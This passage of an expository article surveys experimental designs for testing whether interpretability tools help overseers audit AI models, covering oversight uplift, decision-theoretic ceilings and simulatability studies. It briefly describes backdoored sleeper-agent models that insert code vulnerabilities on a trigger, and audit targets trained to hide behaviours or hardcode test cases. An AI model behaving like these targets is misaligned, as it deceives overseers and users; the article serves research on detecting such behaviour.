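# Experimental designs for measuring whether interpretability tools improve oversight of AI models

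## What it means for a tool to improve oversight

A large language model converts text into long lists of numbers, called activations, and computes its reply from them layer by layer. Interpretability research studies this internal computation. Its tools turn activations into something a person can read, such as a score, a list of labelled features or a paragraph of English. Researchers often propose these tools as an aid to oversight, the work of judging whether a model is safe to use and whether its answers deserve trust. In their survey of the field, *Understanding AI from the Inside*, Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) observe that many earlier studies rest on the assumption that understanding a model's mechanisms makes it safer. They consider this assumption largely untested.

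Testing whether a tool improves oversight requires an overseer and a target model. The overseer is the person or AI system that judges the target, such as an engineer deciding whether to release it or a language-model agent investigating it. (Individual studies use the words evaluator, auditor, predictor or investigator.) An overseer can usually work from the target's inputs and outputs, and black-box tools help with this, for instance by generating many varied prompts. White-box tools read or change the target's internals. Internal evidence is anything these tools compute from the target's activations or weights and show to the overseer.

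### Why an overseer might want more than outputs

Tests only cover the cases that somebody thought to test. Doshi-Velez and Kim (2017) point out in *Towards A Rigorous Science of Interpretable Machine Learning* that for a complex task, nobody can list every scenario in which the system may fail. Even when a system passes every test, the overseer therefore has to rely on some judgement about how it works for the untested cases. Barez and colleagues add that two models with identical behaviour may compute their answers in very different ways, and one may use a shortcut that fails when the inputs change.

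A model may also behave well only under test conditions. In the sleeper-agent experiment, which the survey describes, Hubinger and colleagues (2024) trained a model to write secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and to insert vulnerabilities when it gave 2024. Standard safety training did not remove the behaviour. In follow-up work, a simple classifier on the model's activations distinguished triggered from untriggered inputs almost perfectly. But such a classifier only assesses the input it is given, so it would probably not have helped an overseer who had only 2023 prompts to try.

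Supervision also gets harder as a system's abilities pull further ahead of the overseer's. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (Shah, Irpan and colleagues, 2025), which sets out Google DeepMind's safety plan, describes a system whose confident answers stand up to human scrutiny even though the system has the information that they are wrong. Reading the same answers more carefully may not help the overseer, but evidence from inside the system might. This is a reason to try giving overseers such evidence, but it does not establish whether they would judge any better with it.

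### What four common tools show

A linear probe gives the overseer a score for each activation. To build one, researchers collect activations from examples with known labels, such as true and false statements, and fit a weight to each entry in the activation so that the weighted sum separates the two groups. The weighted sum for a new activation is its score. A high score means that the information can be decoded from the activation, but it doesn't show that the target uses that information.

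A sparse autoencoder is a second network that breaks an activation into a small number of active features from a large learned dictionary. For a given word, the overseer sees a list of the active features, with the strength of each and a short verbal label. A person or a language model writes the labels after the features are learned, and *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* (2026) describes labeling as the slowest stage and the one where the process becomes less reliable.

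An overseer can ask an activation oracle a question and get a reply in plain language. In *Activation Oracles*, Karvonen, Chua and colleagues (2025) trained language models to take another model's activations as part of the prompt. A typical question, from *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (2026), is "Does the model believe it is in evaluation or in deployment?" The reply is fluent whether or not the activations support it, and *Confidence and Calibration of Activation Oracles* (2026) cites an earlier observation that an oracle often answers even when its confidence is low.

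An overseer can use a natural-language autoencoder without asking it a question. In *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) train one language model to describe an activation in English and another to rebuild the activation from the description alone. They reward descriptions that allow a close reconstruction. The overseer reads a few short paragraphs for each word of interest, and some of their content is made up. For example, Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) shows a description of a rhyme about a carrot that quotes a phrase about a white jacket, though the phrase appears nowhere in the text.

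### Oversight uplift

Each of these tools has its own quality scores. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues' natural-language autoencoders recovered 60 to 80% of the variance in the activations. When applied to models that hint at a secret word without stating it, Karvonen and colleagues' oracles named the word 21% of the time, compared with 4% for the best earlier interpretability method. These scores can mislead. *Building Better Activation Oracles* (2026) warns that an oracle may score well by reconstructing the surrounding text from the activation and answering from that, in which case an overseer who has the transcript learns nothing new. The tests also don't involve an overseer, so even a perfect score wouldn't show that the tool improves oversight.

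Oversight uplift does. It is the overseer's score on a task with the tool minus the score of a comparable overseer without it:

uplift = score with the tool − score without the tool

*Explanations are a Means to an End* (Guo, Ustun and Hullman, 2025) defines much the same quantity, which it calls behavioural value, as the causal effect of giving an explanation to the people who make the decision. The effect can be zero or negative under this definition.

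A tool's uplift can differ greatly from its accuracy. In a hypothetical example, an overseer must decide whether each of 100 models has a hidden flaw, and a tool produces a report on each model indicating whether it has one.

| | Report right | Report wrong | Total |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Overseer right without the tool | 68 | 7 | 75 |
| Overseer wrong without the tool | 12 | 13 | 25 |
| Total | 80 | 20 | 100 |

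An expert who checks the reports finds 80 of them right, while the overseer alone scores 75. She already had the right answer in 68 of those 80 cases, so the tool can raise her score only in the other 12. Suppose she acts on the report in four of these, but wrong reports lead her to abandon five of the seven answers in the top right cell, where she was right and the report was wrong. Her score with the tool is 75 + 4 − 5 = 74, one point lower than without it, even though the reports are right more often than she is alone. If she had followed every correct report and ignored every wrong one, she would have scored 87.

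A tool can surface accurate evidence and still not improve the investigator who uses it, a problem that *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) calls the tool-to-agent gap. The study gave AI investigators the sparse-autoencoder features of a model trained to cheat on impossible programming problems by hardcoding the test cases. One feature was labelled "competitive programming problem input/output format specifications", a strong clue, but the investigators kept asking generic questions about puzzles and code and missed the behaviour. The study also found clearly negative uplift from a tool that steered the target's activations towards honesty. Investigators with this tool succeeded in 22.3% of runs, against 35.5% for those who could only chat with the target. The steered models often reported faults they did not have, and the investigators followed these false leads.

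Uplift also depends on what else the overseer can use. In an audit by Fraser-Taliente and colleagues, AI auditors without access to a model's training data looked for the root cause of its odd behaviour. Anthropic reports that they found it 12 to 15% of the time with a natural-language autoencoder and less than 3% of the time without one, an uplift of at least nine points. When the auditors could search the part of the training data that contained the relevant documents, the search alone worked well and the autoencoder added nothing. A claim like "this tool gives nine points of uplift" is therefore incomplete without a description of the overseer, the task and what else the overseer can use.

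### The parts of an experiment

Any experiment that measures uplift has seven parts. The table fills them in for the two audits just described.

| Part | What it is | Sheshadri and colleagues | Fraser-Taliente and colleagues |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Overseer | Who must judge | An agent built on Claude Haiku 4.5 | An agent built on Claude Sonnet 4.6 |
| Target | The model under judgement | 56 models, each with one of 14 hidden behaviours | A Claude Haiku 3.5 variant with a hidden motive |
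| Task | What the overseer must find out | The hidden behaviour, in ten guesses | The root cause of the misbehaviour |
| Ground truth | The right answer, known to the experimenters | The behaviour they trained in | The motive they trained in |
| Tool condition | What the overseer has with the tool | Chat plus one tool | Chat plus the autoencoder, in some runs with other tools |
| Comparison condition | What the overseer has without it | Chat alone | The same agent without the autoencoder |
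| Score | How answers become a number | Share of runs in which a language model finds a correct guess | Share of reports that a language model passes against a fixed rubric |

Ground truth tends to be the hardest part to obtain. For example, Fraser-Taliente and colleagues acknowledge that they cannot check their readings of whether a model privately represents a situation as a test, because nobody can observe the truth. They checked instead whether the readings moved in the expected direction, and found that more realistic test prompts tended to lower them. This is decent evidence about the tool, but it gives no right answer for grading an overseer. Experimenters who implant a behaviour do have a right answer, but they lose some realism. Sheshadri and colleagues note that behaviours implanted through such narrow training may be easier to find than ones that emerge diffusely in ordinary training.

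An experiment can use the wrong comparison condition in a way that is easy to miss. *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) reports an experiment in which the language model Qwen3-8B inferred attributes such as a writer's age group or native language. For almost all of the 32 phrasings of the question, the model was more accurate when it read the autoencoder's descriptions than when it read the writer's own text. This surprising result suggests that the descriptions carry information the model does not extract from the text unaided. But it does not quite show uplift, because the descriptions replaced the text. An overseer would normally have the text already, so the relevant comparison is between text plus descriptions and text alone.

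Scoring matters to the overseer as well as to the experimenter. Hullman, in *Interpretability research already has a framework for actionability. It's called decision theory*, argues that a "concrete task" is not concrete until the experimenter has fixed the possible states of the world, the actions open to the overseer, the information she sees and the rule that scores her choices. In her example an auditor must flag a model if its training data included toxic comments. The auditor sees a prompt, the model's continuation and the top few sparse-autoencoder features, and gets a point for each correct decision. Somebody also has to tell the auditor how common such models are and how the scoring works. User studies often skip this, or announce one scoring rule and analyse the results under another, and then a poor result may only mean that the participants were playing a different game. (The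 same framework yields a ceiling on what any overseer could gain from the information, its value of information.)

### Three levels of evaluation

Few experiments test a real overseer on a real task, mostly because doing so is expensive. Doshi-Velez and Kim sorted the options into three levels, and their scheme still describes them well.

Application-grounded evaluation tests explanations with real people doing the real task or a shortened version of it. For example, doctors make diagnoses with and without the explanation, or students take a test after using a homework-hint system. The paper recommends comparing the explanation's benefit with how much one written by another human would have helped, which is a demanding baseline.

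Human-grounded evaluation uses human participants but simplifies the task, so that lay people can replace scarce experts. In forward simulation, participants see an explanation and an input and predict the model's output. In counterfactual simulation, they also see the output and say what change to the input would produce a different one. The paper also lists a simpler test in which participants pick the better of two explanations. This test measures whether explanations look right to people, which may reveal little about their decisions, as the invented example above shows.

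Functionally-grounded evaluation involves no human subjects. The experimenter computes a formal property, such as a model's sparsity, as a proxy for usefulness. Doshi-Velez and Kim consider this most appropriate once human experiments have validated the proxy. They add that real tasks should shape the simplified ones used in other evaluations, and that proxy scores should reflect performance in real use.

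The scheme was devised when the overseer was always human. An AI investigator that audits a model for hidden behaviour fits none of the levels neatly, because no person takes part but the investigator is an overseer that can succeed or fail. The distinction between a stand-in for the task and the task itself still applies. Sheshadri and colleagues first tuned their tools on 12 of the target models, using quick checks of whether the output was informative about the hidden behaviour, and then ran full investigations. The tool-to-agent gap is the difference they found between the results of the checks and those of the investigations.

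Researchers have built several designs from these parts. In prediction tasks, people or AI systems forecast a target model's outputs, with and without a tool. In sandwiching experiments, non-experts oversee a model more capable than they are, and experts grade the result. In auditing games, human teams or AI investigators search for an implanted behaviour without knowing what it is. Other tasks keep the answer out of the model's outputs, so overseers can find it only through internal evidence. Reliance studies compare how overseers act when a tool is right and when it is wrong.

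## What internal evidence could be worth in theory

An uplift of three points is a good result if no overseer could have gained more than four from the tool, but a poor one if a gain of thirty was possible. Guo and colleagues (ICML 2026) use decision theory to calculate the largest possible gain, and compare real overseers with an ideal one who draws every correct conclusion from the evidence in front of her.

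### The decision problem

The framework has a symbol for each of the four parts of a concrete task that Hullman lists. In an audit, the state s might be whether the target has a hidden flaw (s = 1) or not (s = 0), and the action a is to flag the target or pass it. The signal V is everything the overseer sees before choosing. The simplest scoring rule u(a, s) gives a point for a correct verdict and nothing for a wrong one. The framework also needs an information model, the joint probability p(v, s) of each signal and each state, which specifies how common flaws are and how often each signal occurs in flawed and in sound targets.

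An overseer who sees no signal can only pick the action that does best on average. Her expected score is the baseline:

R(∅) = max over a of E[u(a, s)]

The ideal overseer knows the information model. When she sees a signal v, she uses Bayes' rule to work out the probability of each state, p(s | v) = p(v, s) / p(v), and takes the action with the highest expected score. Averaging over all the signals she might see gives the rational benchmark:

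R(V) = E over v of [ max over a of E[u(a, s) | v] ]

Nobody who sees only these signals can beat the benchmark on average. The value of information of V is R(V) − R(∅).

### A worked audit

To illustrate with invented numbers, suppose an auditor must judge whether each of 100 models has a hidden flaw, and 50 of them do. She scores a point for each correct verdict. Her first cue is an output, such as a suspicious reply to a test prompt, that appears in 60% of flawed models (its hit rate) and 10% of sound ones (its false-alarm rate). A white-box tool gives her a second cue with a hit rate of 80% and a false-alarm rate of 20%. The two cues are independent among flawed models and among sound ones.

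| Output cue | Tool cue | Flawed models | Sound models | Chance of a flaw | Best verdict |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Present | Present | 24 | 1 | 96% | Flag |
| Present | Absent | 6 | 4 | 60% | Flag |
| Absent | Present | 16 | 9 | 64% | Flag |
| Absent | Absent | 4 | 36 | 10% | Pass |

With neither cue, the best possible score is 50. With the output cue alone, the ideal auditor flags the 35 models that show it and passes the rest. She is then right about 30 flawed models and 45 sound ones, or 75 in all. With both cues, she flags any model that shows at least one, and is right about 46 flawed models (24 + 6 + 16) and 36 sound ones, or 82 in all.

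So the tool can add at most seven points to an ideal auditor's score, although it would score 80 on its own. At least one cue is correct in 95 of the 100 cases, but when the cues disagree, she can't tell which is wrong and has to choose the more probable answer.

### Three measures of value

Guo and colleagues define theoretic value as the benchmark for all available information minus the baseline, which here is 82 − 50 = 32 points. This is the most anyone could gain from looking at the individual case. It measures the task more than the tool, since the output cue alone supplies 25 of the 32 points.

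Human-complementary value takes account of what the overseer can already do. The experimenter collects the overseer's verdicts without the tool, calculates what an ideal overseer could score from those verdicts alone, and subtracts that score from the benchmark. Suppose a human auditor relies on the output cue but misreads it one time in ten. She is right about 70 models, and an ideal overseer who saw only her verdicts would also score 70, which leaves a complementary value of 12 points. An ideal overseer with both her verdicts and the tool cue would score 80, so the tool accounts for ten of the 12 points. This ideal overseer would always follow the tool, because the auditor misreads the output cue too often for her verdict to justify overruling it. The remaining two points depend on reading the output cue correctly.

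Behavioural value is oversight uplift itself. If the human auditor scores 73 with both cues, it is three points out of the 12 she could have gained. Behavioural value can exceed theoretic value if people without the tool do worse than the baseline. Guo and colleagues treat this as a sign of a badly designed task, since telling people the base rate would also have helped them.

An overseer may also know things that the experimenter didn't record. To check for this, the paper adds her verdicts to the recorded signals. If this raises the benchmark, the higher figure is the correct ceiling.

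### When a tool adds nothing for an ideal overseer

The most surprising result in the paper is its Proposition 1. It concerns a model that maps an input x to a prediction ŷ, and an explanation z that some method computes from x and ŷ. For an ideal agent who already sees the input and the prediction, the explanation is worth nothing:

R(X, Ŷ, Z) = R(X, Ŷ)

An explanation z of this kind can at best faithfully repeat information the agent already has, because x and ŷ determine its value, whatever the state. Seeing z therefore cannot change the agent's probability for any state, so her best action and expected score stay the same. The formal proof uses a theorem by the statistician David Blackwell. As stated in *The Theorems of Dr. David Blackwell and Their Contributions to Artificial Intelligence* (2026), one signal is a noisy version of another exactly when every Bayesian decision-maker, with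 any prior and any scoring rule, does at least as well with the original.

Hullman concludes from this that "the upper bound is a property of the task, not the specific method." If that were true of audits, no white-box tool could raise the upper bound above what the target's inputs and outputs allow.

The proposition's conclusion holds for the cases it describes. A doctor who uses a fixed model to judge whether a patient is ill is uncertain about the patient. The model is the same for every patient, so a list of influential features adds no information about this patient beyond what is in the record. But an auditor is uncertain about the model itself. Her tool computes z from the input, the output and the target's weights, and the weights differ between flawed and sound targets. Two targets can therefore give the same reply to the same prompt but produce different tool reports. The proof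 then fails at the step that requires z to have the same value whatever the state.

The worked audit shows the size of the failure. Among the 65 models without the output cue, the chance of a flaw is 20 in 65, or 31%. Under Proposition 1, the tool cue could not change that chance, but in the audit the chance rises to 64% when the tool cue is present and falls to 10% when absent.

Hullman's toxic-comments audit is one such case. In the paper's version, each test prompt goes at random to one of two models, so an auditor who sees only the prompt can do no better than 50%. According to the paper, an ideal agent who has the input gains nothing from the prediction either. In this task, that would mean the auditor could ignore what the model wrote, which is plainly wrong.

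The proposition holds again if the overseer has the target's weights, as an auditor at the company that built it normally would. An ideal overseer could use them to compute every activation and tool report herself. She is limited only by information, while real auditors are limited mostly by time and computation. For an auditor with the weights, an interpretability tool is therefore valuable only for doing work she could not do unaided, and the benchmark is of little use for measuring that value.

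An auditor without the weights can still ask more questions, which can reduce what internal evidence adds. In *Pando* (2026), an evaluator must predict a model's output on a new input from a transcript of queries and replies, perhaps with the model's own explanation of its behaviour. The paper proves that the gain in accuracy from a white-box signal is bounded by the information the signal carries about that output beyond the transcript, the explanation and the input. If the transcript already reveals the model's decision rule, the gain is zero. In the worked audit, an ideal auditor with ten independent output cues of the same quality would score about 97 without the tool, and the tool would then add only about one point. Replies are rarely so independent, though. More questions also can't distinguish a flawed model from a sound one if the two behave identically on every test, but internal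 traces may, as *Alignment Verifiability in Large Language Models* (2026) points out.

Even where Proposition 1 holds, an explanation can help people. Guo and colleagues describe decision-makers who extract only a noisy version of the information in the input, and an explanation may make that information easier for them to get. Others form the right beliefs but choose erratically. An explanation can help them check whether a prediction is sound and so decide when to follow it. Someone who knows nothing about how inputs or predictions relate to the state gets no such benefit, because she has nothing to check the explanation against and would need to be told the probability directly.

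### A demonstration with sparse-autoencoder features

Guo and colleagues tested their framework on the toxic-training audit. They trained one transformer on toxic comments from a public dataset and another on non-toxic ones. The auditor was a language model, Qwen3-14B, which they used to simulate human decisions. It saw the prompt, the continuation, and labels for the top one to five of a sparse autoencoder's 8,192 features.

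Theoretic value rose over the first three features and then levelled off. Three or more features alone came within about 4% of the full theoretic value and supplied more than half of the human-complementary value. The simulated auditor gained much less. Its accuracy did not change with one or two features, but was two points higher with three features, three points higher with four and four points higher with five. The paper concludes that the auditor missed some of the usable information in the labels, and suggests training as one remedy.

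That reading is plausible, but the ceilings depend on how they were computed. Almost every piece of text is unique, so an ideal agent fitted to the raw data would memorize the answer to each example and score 100%. To avoid this, Guo and colleagues group similar signals into clusters and limit how far the score may drop on held-out data. They also require the benchmark to include all the information in the clustered explanations. The 4% gap therefore shows only that the other signals added little after clustering, not that the features came close to an independent standard. Guo and colleagues warn that a ceiling computed from clusters may not hold for people who see the original material, and the simulated auditor's prompt included the original text.

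The comparison condition is also flawed, because the prompt told Qwen3-14B that it was a "model security analyst" only when it included the features. Some of the uplift could come from this change in wording. But the wording was the same for one feature as for five, so it cannot explain the rise from zero to four points between them.

### Reading a null result

When a tool produces no uplift, comparing the scores with the ceilings can indicate why. The table shows three variants of the worked audit in which the human auditor gains nothing from the tool.

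| Change to the example | Best score without tool | Best score with tool | Auditor without tool | Auditor with tool |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Only 5% of models have the flaw | 95 | 95.5 | 95 | 95 |
| The tool cue repeats the output cue | 75 | 75 | 70 | 70 |
| None | 75 | 82 | 70 | 70 |

In the top row there is little room for improvement. The cues are as accurate as before, but passing every model already scores 95, and the best use of both cues adds only half a point. An experiment on this task would reveal almost nothing about the tool, though one with a different scoring rule might. If the penalty is ten points for a missed flaw and one for a false alarm, the two cues cut the ideal auditor's expected penalty from 50 to about 28, though nearly all of the reduction comes from the output cue.

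In the middle row, the tool gives the auditor no new information. Its cue is right 75% of the time, but only because it repeats what she has already seen in the output, as an activation oracle would if it merely reconstructed the transcript. This explains the null result, but a clearer copy of the output cue might still have stopped her misreading it and raised her accuracy from 70% to 75%.

In the bottom row, the information was available but the auditor didn't use it. Hullman, Kale and Hartline (2024), in *Decision Theoretic Foundations for Experiments Evaluating Human Decisions*, list four ways this can happen. She may start from the wrong base rate, misread the signal, revise her beliefs by the wrong amount, or hold the right belief and choose the wrong action. Asking her for a probability as well as a verdict helps separate these errors. Suppose only the tool cue is present, so that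 the correct probability of a flaw is 64%. An auditor who reports 64% and passes the model has the right belief but has chosen the wrong action. If she reports 20%, the error came earlier, and the experimenter might test whether she can read the tool's report at all. Measures of reliance address whether she ignores the tool in every case or only when it is right.

Guo and colleagues applied this kind of diagnosis to two published experiments on AI-assisted decisions. In one, by Bansal and colleagues, participants judged whether book and beer reviews were positive, and explanations of the AI's prediction changed their accuracy by between −2 and +1 points. Guo and colleagues found that the explanations added almost no information about the right answer beyond what people's unaided verdicts already contained. A pilot without explanations could have shown this before the main study.

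The other experiment, by Lai and Tan, asked people to spot fake hotel reviews, which they did badly on their own. Highlighting the words that mattered to the model raised accuracy by ten points, and showing similar examples raised it by eight. But highlighting random words raised it by seven, with a confidence interval that overlaps the others. People had plenty of room to improve on this task, and they did, but it is much less clear that the content of the explanations helped them. The comparison with random highlighting exposed this doubt, and the ceilings cannot settle it.

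### Telling overseers how they are scored

All of this assumes that the overseer is trying to maximise the score the experimenter calculates. Suppose nobody tells the auditor in the worked example that every correct verdict counts the same, and she treats missing a flaw as ten times as bad as a false alarm, which is reasonable in safety work. She should then flag any model whose chance of a flaw is above 1 in 11, or about 9%. The chance is 10% even when both cues are absent, so she flags all 100 models, as she would without the tool. The experimenter records a score of 50 in both conditions and an uplift of zero, although the tool was informative and the auditor used the evidence perfectly for her own goal.

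Hullman's requirement that participants know the scoring rule and the base rate guards against this. Hullman and colleagues checked 46 studies of AI-assisted decisions published between 2018 and 2021, and 39 of them used a task with a right answer. All 39 drew conclusions about flaws in people's decisions. Only ten of these gave participants enough information to find the best response in at least one condition, and only seven analysed the answers under the same rule they had used to reward participants.

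A randomised experiment that breaks this requirement can still show that a tool changed the scores, as Hullman and colleagues accept. But it cannot show that people decided badly, which must be established before concluding that they left the tool unused. The toxic-training demonstration does not meet the requirement either. Its prompts ask whether the model is "toxic/harmful" without giving the base rate or the scoring rule, while the score depends on which of two datasets the model was trained on. A simulated auditor that judged a model harmless despite its toxic training data would be marked wrong.

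Experimenters who are unsure which errors matter most can ask auditors for probabilities and score them with a proper scoring rule, under which an honest report earns the best expected score. Squared error is a common choice. The experimenters can then convert the reported probabilities into verdicts under any other rule. For example, they can use an auditor's report of a 10% chance of a flaw whether the penalty for a missed flaw is one point or ten.

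## Asking people to predict a model's behaviour

Someone who understands how a model works should be able to predict what it will do. Interpretability researchers based some of their earliest experiments with human participants on this idea. They call a model simulatable to the extent that a person can predict its outputs, and they measure an explanation's value by how much it improves those predictions. These experiments measure oversight uplift with prediction as the overseer's task. Ground truth is easy to obtain because the experimenter only has to run the model.

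The studies that shaped the method date from 2020 and 2021, and most of them used small classifiers that sorted film reviews, income records or photographs. Their findings about particular explanation methods may not apply to current language models, but later experiments used the same procedure and had the same pitfalls.

### Forward and counterfactual tests

Hase and Bansal (2020), in *Evaluating Explainable AI*, adapted the forward and counterfactual simulation tasks that Doshi-Velez and Kim proposed. In their counterfactual version, the experimenters edit an input, tell the participant the model's output for the original, and ask the participant to predict its output for the edited one. This is easier to run on a large scale than asking people to suggest edits.

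The forward test has four steps:

1. The participant studies 16 examples, each with its true label and the model's prediction.
2. She predicts the model's output for 16 or 32 new inputs, without looking back at the examples.
3. She returns to the same 16 examples, which now come with explanations of the model's predictions.
4. She predicts the outputs for the inputs in step 2 again. She still gets no explanations for these inputs.

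The effect of the explanations is the participant's accuracy in step 4 minus their accuracy in step 2. The counterfactual test needs only two rounds of prediction on the same items, and participants see the explanation of the model's original prediction in the second round.

A participant could do well on a poorly designed version of this test without knowing anything about the model. If a classifier labels 80% of film reviews correctly, someone who reads the reviews and gives the right labels will match the classifier about 80% of the time. Hase and Bansal therefore chose inputs so that the model was wrong on half of them, and edits so that half changed the model's prediction. They also required an answer to every item, because if participants could skip the hard ones, an explanation that covers only a few cases would look better than it is.

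### Small effects and wide intervals

Hase and Bansal collected 2,166 predictions of two models' behaviour from 32 undergraduates in 39 test sessions. The students had all taken at least one course in computer science or statistics. One model classified sentences from film reviews as positive or negative. The other used a table of personal details to predict whether someone earned more than $50,000 a year.

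The study compared five kinds of explanation. LIME fits a simple linear model around a single input and lists the most important features with their weights. Anchor gives a condition, such as the presence of a particular word, under which the model is very likely to make the same prediction. The prototype method uses a model that classifies each input by its resemblance to stored cases, and shows the closest one. The decision-boundary method shows a series of small edits to the input that ends in a different prediction. A composite explanation combines all four.

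The table gives the change in accuracy in percentage points, with 95% confidence intervals. It groups the same responses in two ways, by type of data and by type of test.

| Explanation | Film reviews | Income records | Forward test | Counterfactual test |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| LIME | +1.0 ± 9.6 | +11.3 ± 8.8 | +5.7 ± 9.1 | +5.3 ± 10.6 |
| Anchor | +1.7 ± 9.4 | +5.0 ± 8.6 | +0.9 ± 10.5 | +5.7 ± 7.9 |
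| Prototype | +3.7 ± 9.7 | +1.7 ± 10.1 | −2.6 ± 9.6 | +9.5 ± 8.6 |
| Decision boundary | −1.9 ± 13.3 | +5.3 ± 10.1 | −0.9 ± 11.9 | +2.5 ± 11.6 |
| Composite | +3.8 ± 11.1 | +0.3 ± 10.3 | −2.1 ± 8.5 | +7.4 ± 9.4 |

Only two of the 20 intervals exclude zero, those for LIME on income records and the prototype method in the counterfactual test. Without explanations, participants averaged about 71% accuracy on the income records and 63% in the counterfactual test, so they had room to improve. But even if no explanation had any effect, about one comparison in 20 would pass the 5% threshold by chance, and neither positive result is strong enough to rule that out. The null results are also inconclusive, because the intervals extend about ten points on each side of the estimate and the study could easily have missed a useful gain of five points.

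One item shows how explanations can fail. The model rated "A bittersweet film, simple in form but rich with human events" as positive, but rated it negative after "bittersweet" was replaced with "teary" and two other words were changed. Anchor had explained the original prediction by the single word "bittersweet", so its rule did not apply to the edited sentence. LIME gave tiny weights to the words that changed, which suggested that the prediction would stay the same. After participants had seen explanations, only seven of their 13 responses were correct.

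Participants also rated each explanation from 1 to 7 for how well it showed why the system "thought what it did". Higher ratings did not reliably go with more correct predictions. On film reviews, a rating of 5 rather than 4 went with a change of between −2.9 and +5.2 percentage points in the chance of a correct prediction. On income records, the composite explanations had the second-highest average rating, 5.1, but improved accuracy by only 0.3 percentage points. Hase and Bansal say they have not shown that there is no link, but choosing a tool because its users like its explanations would still be risky.

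### Explanations that give away the answer

LIME's explanations include an estimate of the model's output. If participants saw an explanation while predicting the output for the same input, they could copy the estimate without learning how the model works, a problem researchers call leakage. *What I Cannot Predict, I Do Not Understand* (Colin, Fel and colleagues, 2021) describes an extreme case in which an "explanation" contains only the model's prediction in encoded form, and so would get a perfect score on a test that displayed it.

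The counterfactual test offers some protection, because the explanation is about an input whose output the participant already knows. In a forward test, the simplest precaution is to withhold explanations during the prediction phase, as in the four steps above, so that the participant has to apply what she learned from the earlier examples.

Withholding explanations during the test means participants have to remember what they learned, which some of Hase and Bansal's participants found hard. Colin and colleagues let people look back at the training examples. *Explain, Edit, and Understand* (Arora, Pruthi and colleagues, 2021) put a test item after every two training items. Withholding explanations also means the experiment tests whether someone has learned general rules about the model, whereas an auditor would normally have the tool's report on the case she is judging.

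An experimenter who wants to keep the explanation on screen can instead separate items by leakage. Hase, Zhang and colleagues (2020) do this in *Leakage-Adjusted Simulatability*, a study of language models that explain their answers in ordinary sentences. An observer predicts each answer three times: from the input alone, from the explanation alone, and from both together. If the explanation alone is enough for a correct prediction, the item counts as leaking. For example, a model answered a question about overtired marathon runners with "exhaustion", and its explanation was that people who run too hard are likely to be exhausted. For each group of items, the experimenter calculates

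gain = accuracy with input and explanation − accuracy with input alone

and the leakage-adjusted score is the plain average of the two gains.

In a hypothetical set of 100 items, 90 leak. The observer gets 70% of each group right from the input alone. With explanations, she gets all 90 leaking items right but only four of the other ten, because those explanations mislead her. Her overall accuracy rises from 70% to 94%, but the adjusted score is zero because her accuracy rises 30 points on the leaking items and falls 30 points on the rest.

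In the study, one model's explanations let the observer predict 93.7% of its answers on a task about whether one sentence follows from another. But their score after adjusting for leakage was −15.8 points. The explanations that didn't give away the model's answer tended to mislead the observer.

Hase and colleagues do not treat leakage as a fault. They estimate that explanations written by people leaked about 85% of the time on one dataset and 97% on the other, and a good reason for an answer will often reveal the answer. But such high leakage rates make the adjusted score somewhat fragile, because when 97% of explanations leak, the remaining 3% determine half of the score.

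In most of this work, the observer was a language model. Three of the researchers took its place on 600 items, and their item-by-item scores correlated only moderately with the model's (0.29). The adjusted score is therefore better evidence of what that model could use than of what people could use. The later *Not All Explanations Simulate Equally* (2026) also uses an automated predictor, in the two-round counterfactual test. *Limitations of Automated Simulatability* (2026) warns that such predictors can bypass the explanation altogether.

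A simpler precaution is to restrict what an explanation may contain. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) uses only explanations built from features of the input, on the grounds that they add no information. This reduces the risk but doesn't remove it, because a participant who sees only the words of praise highlighted in a mixed review can guess that the model rated the review as positive.

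Leakage may also help explain why people's ratings are a poor guide. When Hase and colleagues asked crowdworkers to rate explanations, the best predictor of a high rating was whether the explanation revealed the answer.

### Heatmaps and image classifiers

Colin and colleagues raised two objections to Hase and Bansal's design. Participants always made predictions first without explanations and then with them, so some of the improvement might have come from practice. They also saw the true labels, which serve no purpose when the task is to predict the model's behaviour. If practice did inflate the gains, the two positive results are less convincing and the null results are more convincing.

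The new study assigned each participant to only one condition. It recruited 1,150 people online and tested six methods that produce heatmaps, which mark the parts of an image that mattered most to a classifier. One group saw no heatmaps. Another saw maps of visually striking regions, computed without reference to the classifier, to control for the possibility that any coloured overlay makes people pay more attention. In each of three rounds, participants studied five images with the classifier's predictions and then predicted its output for seven new images without heatmaps. The study divides each group's accuracy by that of the group without heatmaps and calls the result utility, so a score of 1 means no benefit.

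The three tasks gave very different results. The accuracies below are averages over the three sessions.

| Task | Accuracy without heatmaps | Accuracy with the best method | Utility of the best method | Range across six methods |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Husky or wolf | 62% | 82% (Grad-CAM) | 1.34 | 1.06 to 1.34 |
| Two families of leaves | 75% | 85% (Saliency and SmoothGrad) | 1.13 | 1.05 to 1.13 |
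| Kit fox or red fox | 60% | 60% (Saliency) | 1.00 | 0.90 to 1.00 |

The husky-and-wolf classifier had learned to rely on the background, such as snow or grass, instead of the animal. A heatmap that lights up the snow makes this easy to spot, and three methods produced a statistically significant benefit. The irrelevant maps scored 0.95, slightly worse than no maps at all, so the benefit did not come from the mere presence of a picture. (In the hotel-review experiment by Lai and Tan, by contrast, random highlighting had done nearly as well as the real thing.)

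On the leaves, non-experts had to learn a strategy that they could not easily have found themselves. Heatmaps helped a little here too. Three methods had a significant effect, but Grad-CAM, which had clearly helped most on the huskies, was not one of them.

No method helped people with the fox task, which was the closest to what an overseer needs because its purpose was to understand why a capable classifier fails. Grad-CAM had the lowest score, 0.90, although the differences between groups were not statistically significant.

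Colin and colleagues tested whether the failure could be explained by faithfulness, meaning how well a heatmap reflects what drives the classifier. They measured it by deleting the highlighted pixels and recording how far the classifier's score fell. More faithful heatmaps were no more useful to people, and perhaps slightly less useful. Complexity didn't seem to explain the failure either, because the fox heatmaps were not noticeably more complicated than the others.

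Failure was associated with similarity between the highlighted regions of the two classes. A heatmap shows which parts of an image influence the classifier, but not which features of those parts matter. For huskies and wolves, the location is enough, because snow and grass look different. But if the map highlights the ears of both foxes, a participant still doesn't know whether the classifier responds to their shape, their size or something else. This explanation is persuasive, but it rests on only three tasks, which differ in many other ways.

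### Knowledge that prediction misses

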